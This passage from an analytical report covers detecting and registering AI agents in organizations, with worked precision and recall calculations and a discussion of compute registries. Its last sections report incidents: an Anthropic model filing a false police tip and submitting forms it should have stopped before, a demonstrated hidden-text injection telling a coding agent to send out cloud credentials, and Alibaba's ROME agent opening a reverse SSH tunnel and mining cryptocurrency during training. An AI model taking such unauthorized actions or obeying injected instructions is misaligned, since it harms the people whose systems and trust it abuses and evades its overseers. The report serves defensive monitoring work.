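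A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposes a standard format for describing a signing agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. This could help a website distinguish a shopping agent from a search crawler, but the signer supplies the description. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* similarly distinguishes bots that work for one company from agents that act for individual users. Its "signed agents" program covers the second group.

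Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system. An instance might be a single chat session, so two employees' sessions with the same product would have different identifiers. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes their aim as linking instances to accountable parties. After an incident, an investigator could use an identifier to find the session involved, whereas a Web Bot Auth address might lead only to the company that provides the product. This would work only if the issuer kept accurate records, and the identifier wouldn't show how much freedom the agent had in that session.

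Few agents declared themselves in 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves as Chrome-like browsers and used local or residential IP addresses. Signing may have become more common since 2025.

The least information was available for enterprise agents, with 69 of 104 entries on how they interact with other services missing. A company that rents one may have to ask the vendor whether the agent signs its requests or appears under its own identity in audit logs.

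A missing declaration is weak evidence that no agent is present. In their study of browser fingerprints, Wang and colleagues note that self-identification is voluntary and that even harmless operators may not use it consistently. Some developers have a commercial reason to avoid it. The developer of Browser Use, one of the agents in that study, advertises that it can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

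## Error rates across a whole organization

In the earlier example of 1,000 components, 2% were agents and nearly three in four alerts were false alarms about ordinary software. Agents may be an even smaller share of all the software in a large company. If so, with the same detector, a larger share of alerts would be false.

### From error rates to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate. Out of *N* components, the detector correctly flags *bRN* and wrongly flags (1 − *b*)*FN*. Precision is the correct share of all the alarms, and *N* cancels out:

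precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

Suppose a company has 100,000 software components, of which 500 are agents, and its detector has 90% recall.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 450 | About 100 | 82% |
| 0.05% | 450 | About 50 | 90% |

Better recall would barely improve precision. If the detector with a 1% false positive rate found all 500 agents, its precision would rise only from 31% to 33%, because it would still raise about 995 false alarms among the other 99,500 components. At its original recall, if each alarm took 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take about 360 hours, with more than two thirds of that time spent on ordinary software.

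This argument comes from research on intrusion detection. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them affected by intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one ordinary record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring alarms well before the share fell that low. The traffic figures were assumptions, but false alarms are the limiting factor whenever the target is rare.

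Agents are more common than intrusions, especially among software developers. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments. Suppose 400 of the company's 500 agents are among 10,000 components on developers' laptops, and the other 100 are among the remaining 90,000 components. With a 1% false positive rate everywhere, precision would be 79% on the laptops and 9% elsewhere. The real gap would probably be smaller, because developers also run more of the ordinary software that resembles an agent.

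A false positive rate also needs a time period. An hourly scan examines a component up to 24 times a day. If a detector had a 0.1% false positive rate per scan and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 2,360 different components in a day. If it made the same mistakes on every scan, it would wrongly flag only about 100. Real detectors probably fall in between.

The 1% detector leaves 50 agents unflagged, even though 99.95% of the components it doesn't flag are ordinary software. That percentage is less reassuring than it sounds, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% of all components correctly.

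### What a clean test leaves open

Agent Detector raised no false alarms on the nine benign workloads in its test. If a detector's true false positive rate is *F*, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent non-agents is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

*F*max = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

For nine workloads, the upper end is about 34%. The table applies this formula to tests of different sizes and then to the example company.

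| Non-agents tested, none flagged | Highest compatible rate | False alarms in the company | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34% | About 33,500 | 1% |
| 30 | 12% | About 11,500 | 4% |
| 370 | 1% | About 990 | 31% |
| 3,700 | 0.1% | About 99 | 82% |

A detector that classifies all nine programs correctly could still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm across a whole organization. Running the same nine programs five times doesn't produce 45 independent cases, because a detector will often treat the same program the same way each time.

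The interval also assumes that the test programs are a random sample of the company's software. Three of the nine were deliberately difficult behavioural twins, so the rate for ordinary office software could be much lower than 34%. The rate could also be high for kinds of program that the bench didn't include.

A company can measure the false positive rate on its own computers by running the detector on several thousand randomly chosen components and investigating only those it flags. Because nearly all the components are non-agents, the share of sampled components that are false alarms is very close to the false positive rate. This takes much less work than establishing what every component in the sample does.

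### Counts from the field

Security vendors have published counts of agents in real companies. According to *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026), a large customer of the security company CrowdStrike switched on its agent discovery feature in August 2026 and found 18,000 AI agents active on the customer's endpoints. The customer had approved only 300.

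It isn't clear what the 18,000 are. They could be three coding tools for each of 6,000 employees, or a smaller number of programs counted once per session. In its launch announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) promises an inventory of "every running and dormant agent", which suggests that the product also lists installed agents that nobody is using. Neither the announcement nor the longer product description defines an agent or gives error rates.

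The 300 and the 18,000 may count different things. If the company had approved Claude Code once for all its developers, that one approval could cover thousands of copies, and subtracting 300 from 18,000 would greatly overstate the number of unapproved agents. CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the remaining 17,700 were "shadow AI", or AI the organization hasn't approved.

Many of the detections are probably real agents under Canale and Soulis's definition. They included the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro, which a product list can identify fairly reliably. CrowdStrike says it also discovers previously unknown agents, and errors are more likely among those. In the extreme case where a detector examined 1.8 million components, none of them agents, a 1% false positive rate would produce 18,000 false alarms. A count of detected agents is therefore hard to interpret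 without both the error rate and the number of components examined.

Outsiders can't easily check the count, because the article does not name the customer. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, used the comparison to open a keynote introducing Falcon Guardian, the product that includes the discovery feature, and existing customers could activate it immediately. The figure may be correct, but CrowdStrike had a clear interest in choosing an extreme example for the launch.

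CrowdStrike has also reported smaller gaps. One customer had 150 agents in its inventory, and CrowdStrike found more than 500. That is a little over three times the number listed, whereas the number found in the August case was about 60 times the number approved. Another customer had not approved any development with agents, and CrowdStrike found over 70 active ones. According to a CrowdStrike sales page, the 150-to-500 comparison comes from the company's own consulting work. Customers who pay for such an assessment may already suspect that their inventory is incomplete, so their results don't show what is normal elsewhere.

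CrowdStrike's larger figures count different things. The company reports more than 1,800 distinct AI applications on its customers' devices and nearly 160 million instances of them, but these include AI applications of all kinds, not only agents. According to Columbus, CrowdStrike also told investors that there are roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research that it did not identify. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, far fewer than a Fortune 500 company normally has, so the 18,000 figure and the 90-per-employee figure are almost certainly based on different units or definitions.

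Surveys provide some independent evidence that employees hide their use of AI. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. Most of this may be ordinary chatbot use, so these figures can't be converted into a number of agents. *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats* (Ward, 2026) cites a survey by the software vendor Nutanix in which 87% of executives said shadow AI creates business risk. This result measures concern and is weak evidence of how many agents their companies have.

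Together, the counts make it fairly likely that many inventories are incomplete, but they don't support a multiplier that another company could apply to its own list. That would require a count with a stated unit and definition, a representative group of companies, and a check of a random sample of the finds.

### Estimating what the detector missed

A company can measure precision by checking a random sample of alarms. If 31 of 100 sampled alarms were triggered by agents, the 95% interval for precision is about 22% to 41%. Recall is harder to measure, but three methods can help.

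To estimate recall, the company can plant harmless test agents on real laptops without telling the people who run the detector. If it plants 40 and the detector finds 36, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 76% to 97%. If the company has confirmed 450 real agents among the alarms, it can estimate the total by dividing by recall, which gives 450 / 0.90 = 500. Using the ends of the recall interval gives a range of about 460 to 590.

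Planting agents to measure a detector's recall works only if the planted agents resemble the real ones. Suppose a company plants 20 copies of known products and 20 private scripts, and the detector finds all the products but only five of the scripts. Its recall on the planted agents is 62.5%. If 90% of the company's real agents are known products and the rest are private scripts, the detector's actual recall is 92.5%.

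The company can correct for this by estimating each kind separately. If the detector found 430 real copies of products and 20 real scripts, the estimated total would be 430 / 1.00 + 20 / 0.25 = 510. The test scripts should also run for realistic periods, because an hourly scan misses most short runs.

The company can also thoroughly audit a random sample of unflagged components by reading their code or testing them on a staging server. This doesn't require guessing what the missed agents look like, but it needs a large sample when agents are rare. In the example company, the 1% detector leaves 50 agents among 98,555 unflagged components. An audit of 1,000 of these would have about a 60% chance of finding no agents, and that result would still be compatible with as many as 360 missed agents.

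The company can find more missed agents with the same effort by sampling the components most likely to be agents. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged components have contacted a model service, and 40 of the 50 missed agents are among them. A random sample of 200 from this group would include about four missed agents. The company would still need a smaller audit of the other unflagged components, because an agent that reaches a model service through an unknown relay wouldn't be in the group.

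**Overlapping detectors.** Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. The same reasoning works with two detectors. Suppose a scan for known products finds 300 agents, a review of OAuth grants finds 200, and 120 agents appear in both lists. The grant review found 120 of the scan's 300 agents, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all agents, its 200 finds imply a total of 500:

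estimated total = 300 × 200 / 120 = 500

The two lists contain 380 different agents, so the estimate implies that both methods missed another 120. If the assumptions hold, the 95% range for the total number of agents is roughly 455 to 545, accounting only for chance variation.

The main assumption is that an agent found by one method is no more likely than any other agent to be found by the other. Agents that aren't known products violate this assumption, because neither method would find, for example, a private script that borrows an employee's saved token. Suppose the company has 800 agents, of which 500 are known products and 300 are such scripts. Both methods search only among the 500, so they can produce the same lists as before, with the same overlap of 120. The estimate would still be 500, and the lists would give no sign of the other 300.

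The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let *p* be an agent's chance of being found by the scan, *q* its chance of being found by the grant review, and *N* the true total. With large numbers of agents, the estimate is approximately

*N* × mean(*p*) × mean(*q*) / mean(*pq*)

When the same agents are hard for both methods to find, mean(*pq*) is greater than mean(*p*) × mean(*q*), so the estimate is too low. In the example, mean(*p*) is 300 / 800, mean(*q*) is 200 / 800 and mean(*pq*) is 120 / 800, so the estimate is 500 agents when there are 800.

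Other mistakes push the estimate up. If 20 of the agents found by both methods are listed under different names and the company fails to match them, the overlap falls to 100 and the estimate rises to 600. False alarms that appear on only one list also inflate it. The company should therefore confirm that each find is an agent and match the lists carefully before calculating. It also helps to pair methods that use different kinds of evidence, and planted scripts can show whether both methods miss the same kinds of agents.

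### Combining detectors

An organization with two detectors can flag a component if either one flags it, or only if both do. The "either" rule usually finds more agents and raises more false alarms. The "both" rule has the opposite effect. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the rates are

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 − (1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂) | 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) |
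| Both | *R*₁*R*₂ | *F*₁*F*₂ |

Suppose the example company combines its endpoint scan, which has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, with a network sensor that has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

| Rule | Agents found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint scan alone | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| Network sensor alone | 400 | 1,990 | 17% |
| Either | 490 | 2,965 | 14% |
| Both | 360 | 20 | 95% |

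The "both" rule produces few false alarms here because the calculation assumes that the two detectors make errors independently. Real detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, both detectors might flag a script that uses a model to write summaries, because both rely partly on contact with a model service. If both wrongly flagged the same 0.5% of ordinary components, the company would get about 500 false alarms instead of 20, and precision would be 42%.

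The "either" rule also helps less when both detectors miss the same agents. If the sensor found only agents that the scan had already found, combining them would leave recall at 90% and only add false alarms. The company can measure the combined error rates by running both detectors on the same planted agents and the same sample of ordinary software, instead of multiplying their separate rates.

The better rule depends on what happens after an alarm. Canale and Soulis's detector shows the user a notice to acknowledge and never blocks anything. A false alarm then takes an employee a few seconds to acknowledge, so a company might accept the "either" rule. Automatically stopping a program is more serious because it could interrupt a payroll run, so it would be reasonable to require both detectors to agree. A company could also combine the rules, sending notices for programs that either detector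 flags and blocking only those that both flag.

### Finding an agent and noticing what it does

A company could have a complete list of its agents and still not know what they are doing. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a case involving an agent it already knew about. It had instructed its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them.

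The false tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never forwarded to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on October 7, 81 days later. Mitchell (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the tip.

Neither an inventory nor a perfect agent detector would have shortened that delay. Anthropic had made the model and started the run, so it already knew an agent was present. It took months to notice one form submission among the model's other actions. The spam label kept the tip from investigators but gave the police no indication that an AI model had written it.

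Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before that step. In such cases, acceptable and unacceptable runs may be identical until the submission. A monitor would need to know the agent's instructions as well as its actions to tell them apart.

The base-rate problem is also worse for detecting improper actions than for detecting agents. Suppose the example company's 500 agents each make 200 tool calls a day, and five of those 100,000 calls are improper. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would catch four or five improper calls a day and raise about 100 false alarms, so its precision would be about 4%. With the same error rates, precision was 82% when the task was to find agents. Detecting rare improper calls is close to the problem Axelsson originally described.

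Vendors have begun to sell this kind of monitoring. Columbus describes a CrowdStrike demonstration in which hidden text on a web page contained instructions for a Claude Code agent to send out its user's cloud credentials. CrowdStrike's software blocked the attempt and then identified 12 agents that had used the same malicious add-on. This shows that a monitor can link an action to a known agent and find related cases. But CrowdStrike chose the attack and ran it under controlled conditions, so the demonstration doesn't indicate how many harmless actions the software would block in ordinary use.

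CrowdStrike also reports that agents now trigger leads for its threat-hunting team at 2.5 times the rate humans do. A lead is only a reason to investigate, and the company doesn't say how many were harmful. If most were harmless, the growth in agents would mainly add to the analysts' workload.

Recall for actions should also count only those detected by a set deadline, because catching a false police tip within an hour is much more useful than catching it after 81 days. A company can test this by having a planted agent take a harmless but forbidden action, such as submitting a marked form on an internal test site, and recording how long it takes someone to notice.

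## What detection means for agent and compute registries

An agent registry is a maintained list of agents with their owners, permissions and purposes. A detector can help fill one, but its alarms need checking first. If the example company copied every alarm from its 1% detector into a registry, the list would have 1,445 entries, 995 of them for ordinary software. It would also be missing 50 of the company's 500 agents.

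How much checking an entry needs depends on what the list is for. Three kinds of list matter here.

| List | Who files an entry | What it contains | What detection can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal agent inventory | The IT department, the agent's owner or a detector | The agent, its owner, devices, permissions and recent activity | Whether listed agents still run, and whether unlisted ones do |
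| Public register | The provider of a system, or a public body that uses it | The provider, the system's name, purpose and status | Whether a system in use has an entry, but not much about its purpose |
| Compute registry | The owner or operator of the hardware | The chips, their location and who controls them | Whether the hardware is there and busy, but rarely which programs it serves |

### Microsoft's inventories

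Microsoft's admin center for its office software has a page called Shadow AI, which lists known agent products that the customer doesn't manage. For each product, Microsoft gives the dates of first use, most recent activity and last detection, and the number of devices and users. It can also give the number of web domains the agent contacted and the amount of data it sent and received. These fields don't include an owner or a purpose.

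The counts cover only the company's devices that run Defender for Endpoint, so an entry with "12 devices" leaves out any agents on devices that Defender could not check. Some usage details appear only if the company also sends its traffic through a separate Microsoft service.

Another page lists agents that a company deliberately installs or builds. This registry covers agents integrated with Microsoft 365 Copilot and, according to Microsoft, lists their capabilities, data sources, custom actions and permissions. It also flags agents whose creators have left the organization, which is useful because those agents may have nobody watching them.

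The number of agents an administrator sees depends on which screen they open. According to Microsoft, the identity screen shows only agents with a Microsoft Entra agent identity, while the fuller inventory also includes agents without one. A third inventory, in Defender, combines agents from supported cloud platforms with those Microsoft finds on endpoints. The home-made backup script has no agent identity and isn't a supported product, so it probably wouldn't appear on any of these screens unless someone registered it.

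### One entry from detection to retirement

Suppose the company adds home-made agents to its own registry. The backup script's entry might develop like this:

1. **Detection.** On March 1, an hourly scan finds `python.exe` on an employee's laptop with a connection to a model service and a shell among its child processes. The company opens an entry with the status "suspected".
2. **Confirmation.** The employee receives a notice and replies that the program repairs failed backups. An engineer reads the code on March 4 and confirms that a model chooses the commands.
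3. **Permissions.** The script has been running with all the employee's rights, so it could delete anything the employee could. The server team gives it a separate account that can only restart backups and delete temporary files.
4. **Review.** On June 1, the employee confirms that the team still needs the script, and the engineer checks that nobody has widened its permissions.
5. **Retirement.** In September, the employee changes jobs and the team switches to a commercial tool. It deletes the script from the laptops, cancels its account and its key for the model service, and marks the entry "retired".

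The second step needs more than the user acknowledgment that Agent Detector records, because clicking on a notice doesn't establish what the program does or who is responsible for it. If the engineer had found the nightly script that only requests a summary, the company would have closed the entry as a false alarm. The company should keep that result too, so that the next scan doesn't open the same entry again.

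Organizations do not always retire the unapproved systems they discover. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 systems that employees had set up without approval. The organizations phased some out, replaced others, and kept the rest, with the IT department or a business team managing them.

A registry should also keep an agent's entry after the agent is gone. Microsoft says an administrator can use its admin center to give an agent a new owner or delete it, and that deletion permanently removes the agent from the inventory. If the company deleted the backup script's entry in September and a scan found another copy in November, nobody could tell that the script had come back. An investigator would also have trouble finding out who was responsible for it in July.

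After the June review, the entry might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Status | Confirmed agent |
| Owner and purpose | Employee 4127, server team; repairs failed backups |
| Permissions | Restart backups, delete temporary files |
| Evidence | Model connection and shell on March 1; engineer read the code on March 4 |
| Confidence | Medium on March 1, high since March 4 |
| Last sighting | May 18 |
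| Last successful scan | June 1 |
| Blind spots | Runs between scans; copies inside WSL 2; approval of single commands |
| Next review | September 1 |

The evidence and confidence fields let a later reader distinguish an engineer's finding from a detector's guess. The company should also test how often findings with each confidence label are correct. If an engineer checks 100 "medium" findings and only 40 are agents, the label overstates how reliable those findings are.

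The date of the last sighting doesn't show when the last successful scan ran. If the detector had been broken since May 18, the lack of later sightings would not be evidence that the agent was gone. Microsoft's Shadow AI page has a "Last scanned" field but defines it as the date of the last detection, so it doesn't show whether later scans ran and found nothing.

Even working scans can miss an agent for months. Suppose the script runs for two minutes once a week, with its connection and shell visible throughout. A randomly timed hourly scan has a 1 in 30 chance of catching each run. The chance of missing all 13 runs in a quarter is

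(29/30)¹³ ≈ 0.64

A company that automatically retired entries after 90 days without a sighting would therefore retire this working agent about two times in three, so it should ask the owner before retiring an entry.

### What each mistake costs

If every entry requires an hour of review each quarter, the 995 false entries in the unchecked list would take about 4,000 hours a year, roughly two full-time jobs. Teams would have to justify the permissions of software that never lets a model choose anything, and they might stop taking the reviews seriously.

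Blocking can do even more harm. An administrator can block a registered agent for every user in the organization. If the company blocked `python.exe` in the same way because of one suspicious script, it would also stop every other Python program, including any that payroll relies on.

If agents need a registry entry to run, a missing entry can also stop a legitimate agent. In 2026, Microsoft replaced the interface that companies used to register agents. Its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned that agents registered only through the old interface would stop working unless someone registered them again before June 15. An approved agent could therefore fail because its owner missed the announcement.

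The harm from a missed agent is harder to notice, because the registry looks complete without it. Suppose an unlisted copy of the backup script uses an employee's saved token to delete last year's backups. The storage service's audit log records only the employee's name. The investigator checks the registry, finds no agent with access to those backups, and concludes that the employee deleted them. Without a registry, the investigator might have been more careful about drawing that conclusion.

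A company-wide headline such as "450 agents, all reviewed" can lead readers to assume that unexamined laptops have no agents. It would be better to report 450 confirmed agents on the 9,000 laptops examined, out of the company's 10,000, with an estimate of how many agents the detector missed on those 9,000. Readers can then see that the other 1,000 laptops were not examined.

### The case for a simple duty to declare

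A company may not need all this record-keeping. It could instead require anyone who starts using an agent to fill in a short form with the agent's purpose, owner and permissions.

Having employees declare their agents on a form takes much less work. At 15 minutes per form or alarm, declaring 500 agents takes 125 hours, while checking the detector's 1,445 alarms takes about 360. Employees who don't use agents aren't monitored. The form can also cover a five-second run or an agent inside WSL 2, which an hourly scan would probably miss. The rule is also clear, because an employee either declared the agent or didn't, and nobody has to interpret "medium confidence".

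The owner also knows things that a detector can't observe. Process records may show that a script deletes files, but not that the server team needs the script until the new backup tool arrives in September.

Declarations are weak because they depend on people being willing to make them. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 survey of 31,000 people in which 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. An employee who expects the company to ban an agent has a reason not to declare it. Even willing employees may leave out a forty-line script because they don't think of it as an agent.

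Evidence on unapproved software also suggests that registries of declared agents would be incomplete. A review of 107 studies, also cited by Canale and Soulis, concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much unapproved software their companies use. In the security vendor's data that Canale and Soulis cite, about half of developers had an MCP server, and some of these servers were missing from the central inventory. These findings cover software in general and several kinds of AI tools, so they don't show how incomplete a registry of declared agents would be.

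Some agents may have nobody who thinks to declare them. An agent can write a script, schedule it and exit, and the new script may call a model itself. Canale and Soulis argue that unapproved software of this kind grows exponentially once it reproduces faster than the organization retires it. In a simplified version of their argument, let *g* be the number of new agents that each existing agent creates per month, and *r* the share that the company retires. The number of agents then changes as

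*N*(*t* + 1) = (1 + *g* − *r*) × *N*(*t*)

With *g* = 10% and *r* = 5%, the number of agents doubles in about 14 months. If *r* is 12% instead, the number slowly falls. Nobody has measured *g* in a real company, and it may be close to zero in most of them. But a company can only retire agents it knows about, so a form that misses agents created by other agents would leave *r* too low among those agents.

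A registry could sensibly rely on declarations for each agent's owner and purpose, and use detection to check those declarations. Suppose a scan leads to 100 confirmed agents, and employees had already declared 70 of them. The declared share is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 79%, but this covers only the kinds of agent that the scan can find. A low share would justify more scanning, and a high one would support keeping the rest of the system simple. The check works best if late declarations carry no penalty, because a penalty gives employees a reason to hide their agents better.

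### The European Union's public register

Public registers also depend heavily on declarations. The European Union's AI Act provides for a European Commission database of "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must register systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, before putting them on the market or into service. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems. Private companies that buy them generally don't have to, so the database won't show everywhere a system runs. The public can't read some entries, including those for law enforcement.

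The duty depends on a system's intended purpose, not on whether a model chooses its steps. The backup agent would not need an entry, but a similar script that an employee wrote to rank job applicants probably would, because a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use counts as its provider. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that put systems on the market there, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

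In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the core high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the date for the registration article, but that article applies to systems that the postponed sections classify as high-risk, so the registration duty should start to matter in practice in December 2027.

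The amendment also simplified entries for systems that have a listed use but that the provider considers not high-risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. These entries must still name the exemption the provider relies on, but they no longer need to summarize the provider's reasons or list the countries where the system is available. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, which the provider must write before releasing the system.

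An earlier proposal would have removed these systems from the database on the grounds that registering them would be an excessive burden, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final text kept them in, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Keeping them in seems right for a register based on self-classification. If providers could leave the database by deciding that their systems weren't high-risk, outsiders would have no list of the decisions worth checking.

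The amended Act lists agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies" in a set of codes that describe which kinds of system an independent assessment body is competent to examine. This doesn't create a register of agents or a general duty to declare them.

Nobody can yet measure how complete the EU database will be, because the main duties haven't taken effect. Older government inventories give some reason for caution. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate data in most of the federal agency AI inventories it reviewed. Auditors can find a blank field fairly easily, but to find a missing system they need evidence from outside the inventory, such as purchase records, account lists or a scan.

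Detection could help an EU regulator in a similar way. If a hospital's network records showed regular use of a product that sorts emergency patients, the regulator could check the registry for that product. The records wouldn't show whether the provider had described the product's purpose correctly.

### Registries of computing power

A compute registry records computing hardware, or large computing workloads, and who controls them. A US executive order of October 2023 came close to creating one by requiring companies to report very large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU has a related rule for workloads, which requires providers to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

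An authority or a cloud company could use four kinds of record to check such reports:

- **Chip ownership.** Sales and shipping records show who bought accelerators, the specialized chips that run large models, and how many. They don't show who is renting the chips today.
- **Cloud billing.** A bill links a customer to particular machines and hours. It doesn't usually show which programs ran on them, and the customer may be reselling the capacity.
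- **Accelerator use.** Monitoring software can record how busy each chip is, how much memory it uses and how much data it exchanges with other chips. This gives some indication of the type of work.
- **Power.** A meter shows roughly how large a data center is and when it is working hard, but it adds all the jobs in the building together.

All four describe the place where a model runs, which is often not where the agent runs. The backup agent assembles prompts, waits for replies and starts ordinary commands, and any office laptop can do that. The model service does the heavy computation in its own data center. A company could therefore run thousands of agents without owning any accelerators.

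Some agents use substantial hardware of their own. Chang and colleagues found that the sandboxes where agents run their tools used up to 28 GB of memory per session. But sandboxes mostly need ordinary processors and memory, which a registry of AI chips would not cover. In one of their setups, the model runs on a server with accelerators, and the sandbox runs on a separate machine connected over the network.

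One cluster can also serve many agents. Suppose a server can generate 2,000 tokens per second, and each agent needs 200 tokens every 20 seconds because it spends the rest of the time running tools. Each agent then averages 10 tokens per second, so the server could support about 200 agents at once if it had enough memory for their histories. The server's registry entry would be the same whether it served 200 agents, one agent or a chatbot.

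The thresholds in such schemes are also far above what agents need. The US order applied to clusters capable of 10²⁰ calculations per second, roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Yuan and colleagues ran their agent experiments on five sets of tasks using one server with two chips from the H100 family. They told the runs apart by using separate access keys rather than chip records.

### Classifying work from hardware records

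Hardware records can still distinguish some broad kinds of work. Training a large model keeps many chips busy for long periods while they exchange updates, whereas the load on a service that answers requests rises and falls with user demand. A classifier could learn such differences from records of processor and memory use, power draw, and traffic between chips.

Compute registries are usually proposed to support rules on large training runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) examines how governments could verify compliance with such rules by monitoring computing hardware. The paper also cites Nvidia's attempt to detect and limit Ethereum cryptocurrency mining on one of its graphics cards, a limit Nvidia had to reinstate in April 2021. Mining should be easier to detect than an agent because it repeats one known calculation, while an agent can do almost anything.

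There is little direct evidence on whether hardware records can distinguish agents from other users of a model, but measurements of known agents suggest that it would be hard. A model server first processes the prompt and then generates the reply. Yuan and colleagues found that generating replies took 91.0% to 98.6% of the model's time in their agent runs, because the server could reuse its earlier processing of most of each prompt.

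That pattern might look like a signature of agents, but a long chat with stored history could produce it too. The pattern also depends on the server. If too many agents ran at once and their stored histories no longer fit in memory, the server would have to process old prompts again, which would change the pattern even though the agents were still doing the same things.

Chang and colleagues similarly point out that the same application can seem to spend most of its time on the model if the model is slow, or on tools if the sandbox is slow. In five of the ten applications they tested, tools and other components took at least as much time as the model. A classifier trained on one company's servers could therefore fail on another's, even if both run identical agents.

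A record of chip activity would also miss an agent that is waiting between steps, because the agent uses no accelerator time then. In the production data that Chang and colleagues studied, sessions often stayed open for minutes or hours between steps. When an agent resumes, the server often processes its requests together with those of other customers, so the record shows only their combined activity.

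An operator that wants to know which requests come from agents would do better to look for returned tool results in the request logs than to use hardware records, which are more useful for checking whether a data center's declared size and general type of work are plausible.

### The firewall alert at Alibaba

One incident shows how much an investigator can learn from infrastructure records when they also have the agent's own logs. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model developed at Alibaba. The team used reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and training favours the behaviour that succeeds. During each attempt, called an episode, the agent could call tools and run code.

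Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the company's internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

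The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system records and training traces. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. The model's logs for those episodes contained the tool calls that had led to the traffic.

In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that starts inside a network and lets an outside computer connect back into it. The agent had also used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its assigned tasks or necessary to complete them.

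| Record | What it identified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall alerts | The training servers, the times and the kind of traffic | Whether an agent, a person or a faulty setting was responsible |
| Training traces | The episodes in progress at those times | Whether an episode caused the traffic or merely overlapped with it |
| Model logs | The tool calls that led to the traffic | Why the model made them |

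The logs are the strongest evidence, because a logged command that opens the tunnel is much harder to dismiss as a coincidence than a match in time between an alert and an episode. A cluster that trains agents may run many episodes at once, so some episode will often be using tools when an alert arrives. *Let It Flow* plausibly interprets the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, but it gives no number of alerts or episodes, so readers can't judge how common the behaviour was.

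The team already knew that it was training agents on these servers, so the firewall did not discover an unknown agent in this incident. An agent registry could have listed ROME correctly, with an owner and a purpose, and a compute registry could have listed the cluster, but neither entry would have included the tunnel or the mining. The firewall raised the alarm because the traffic broke its rules, so an agent that misused the hardware without unusual traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer. The training curves, which show how well the model is learning, gave no earlier warning.

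More detailed network controls could shorten such an investigation. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a system that uses eBPF programs to filter traffic separately for each sandbox. Each task has its own list of permitted destinations, which the system can change when the task reaches a new stage. In one example, a sandbox can download Python packages but not JavaScript ones. If the system also logged each refused connection, an investigator could start with one sandbox instead of a whole group of servers.

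DeepSeek's system also restricts which files and internal communication channels an agent can use, even when the agent has full administrator rights inside its sandbox. These rules make it harder for the agent to read the system's logs or forge user requests. DeepSeek introduced them mainly to stop agents from finding answers through unintended routes, and describes them as only a partial defence. It would help to store the sandbox's identifier with the agent's registry entry, so that a network alert leads directly to the run and its owner.
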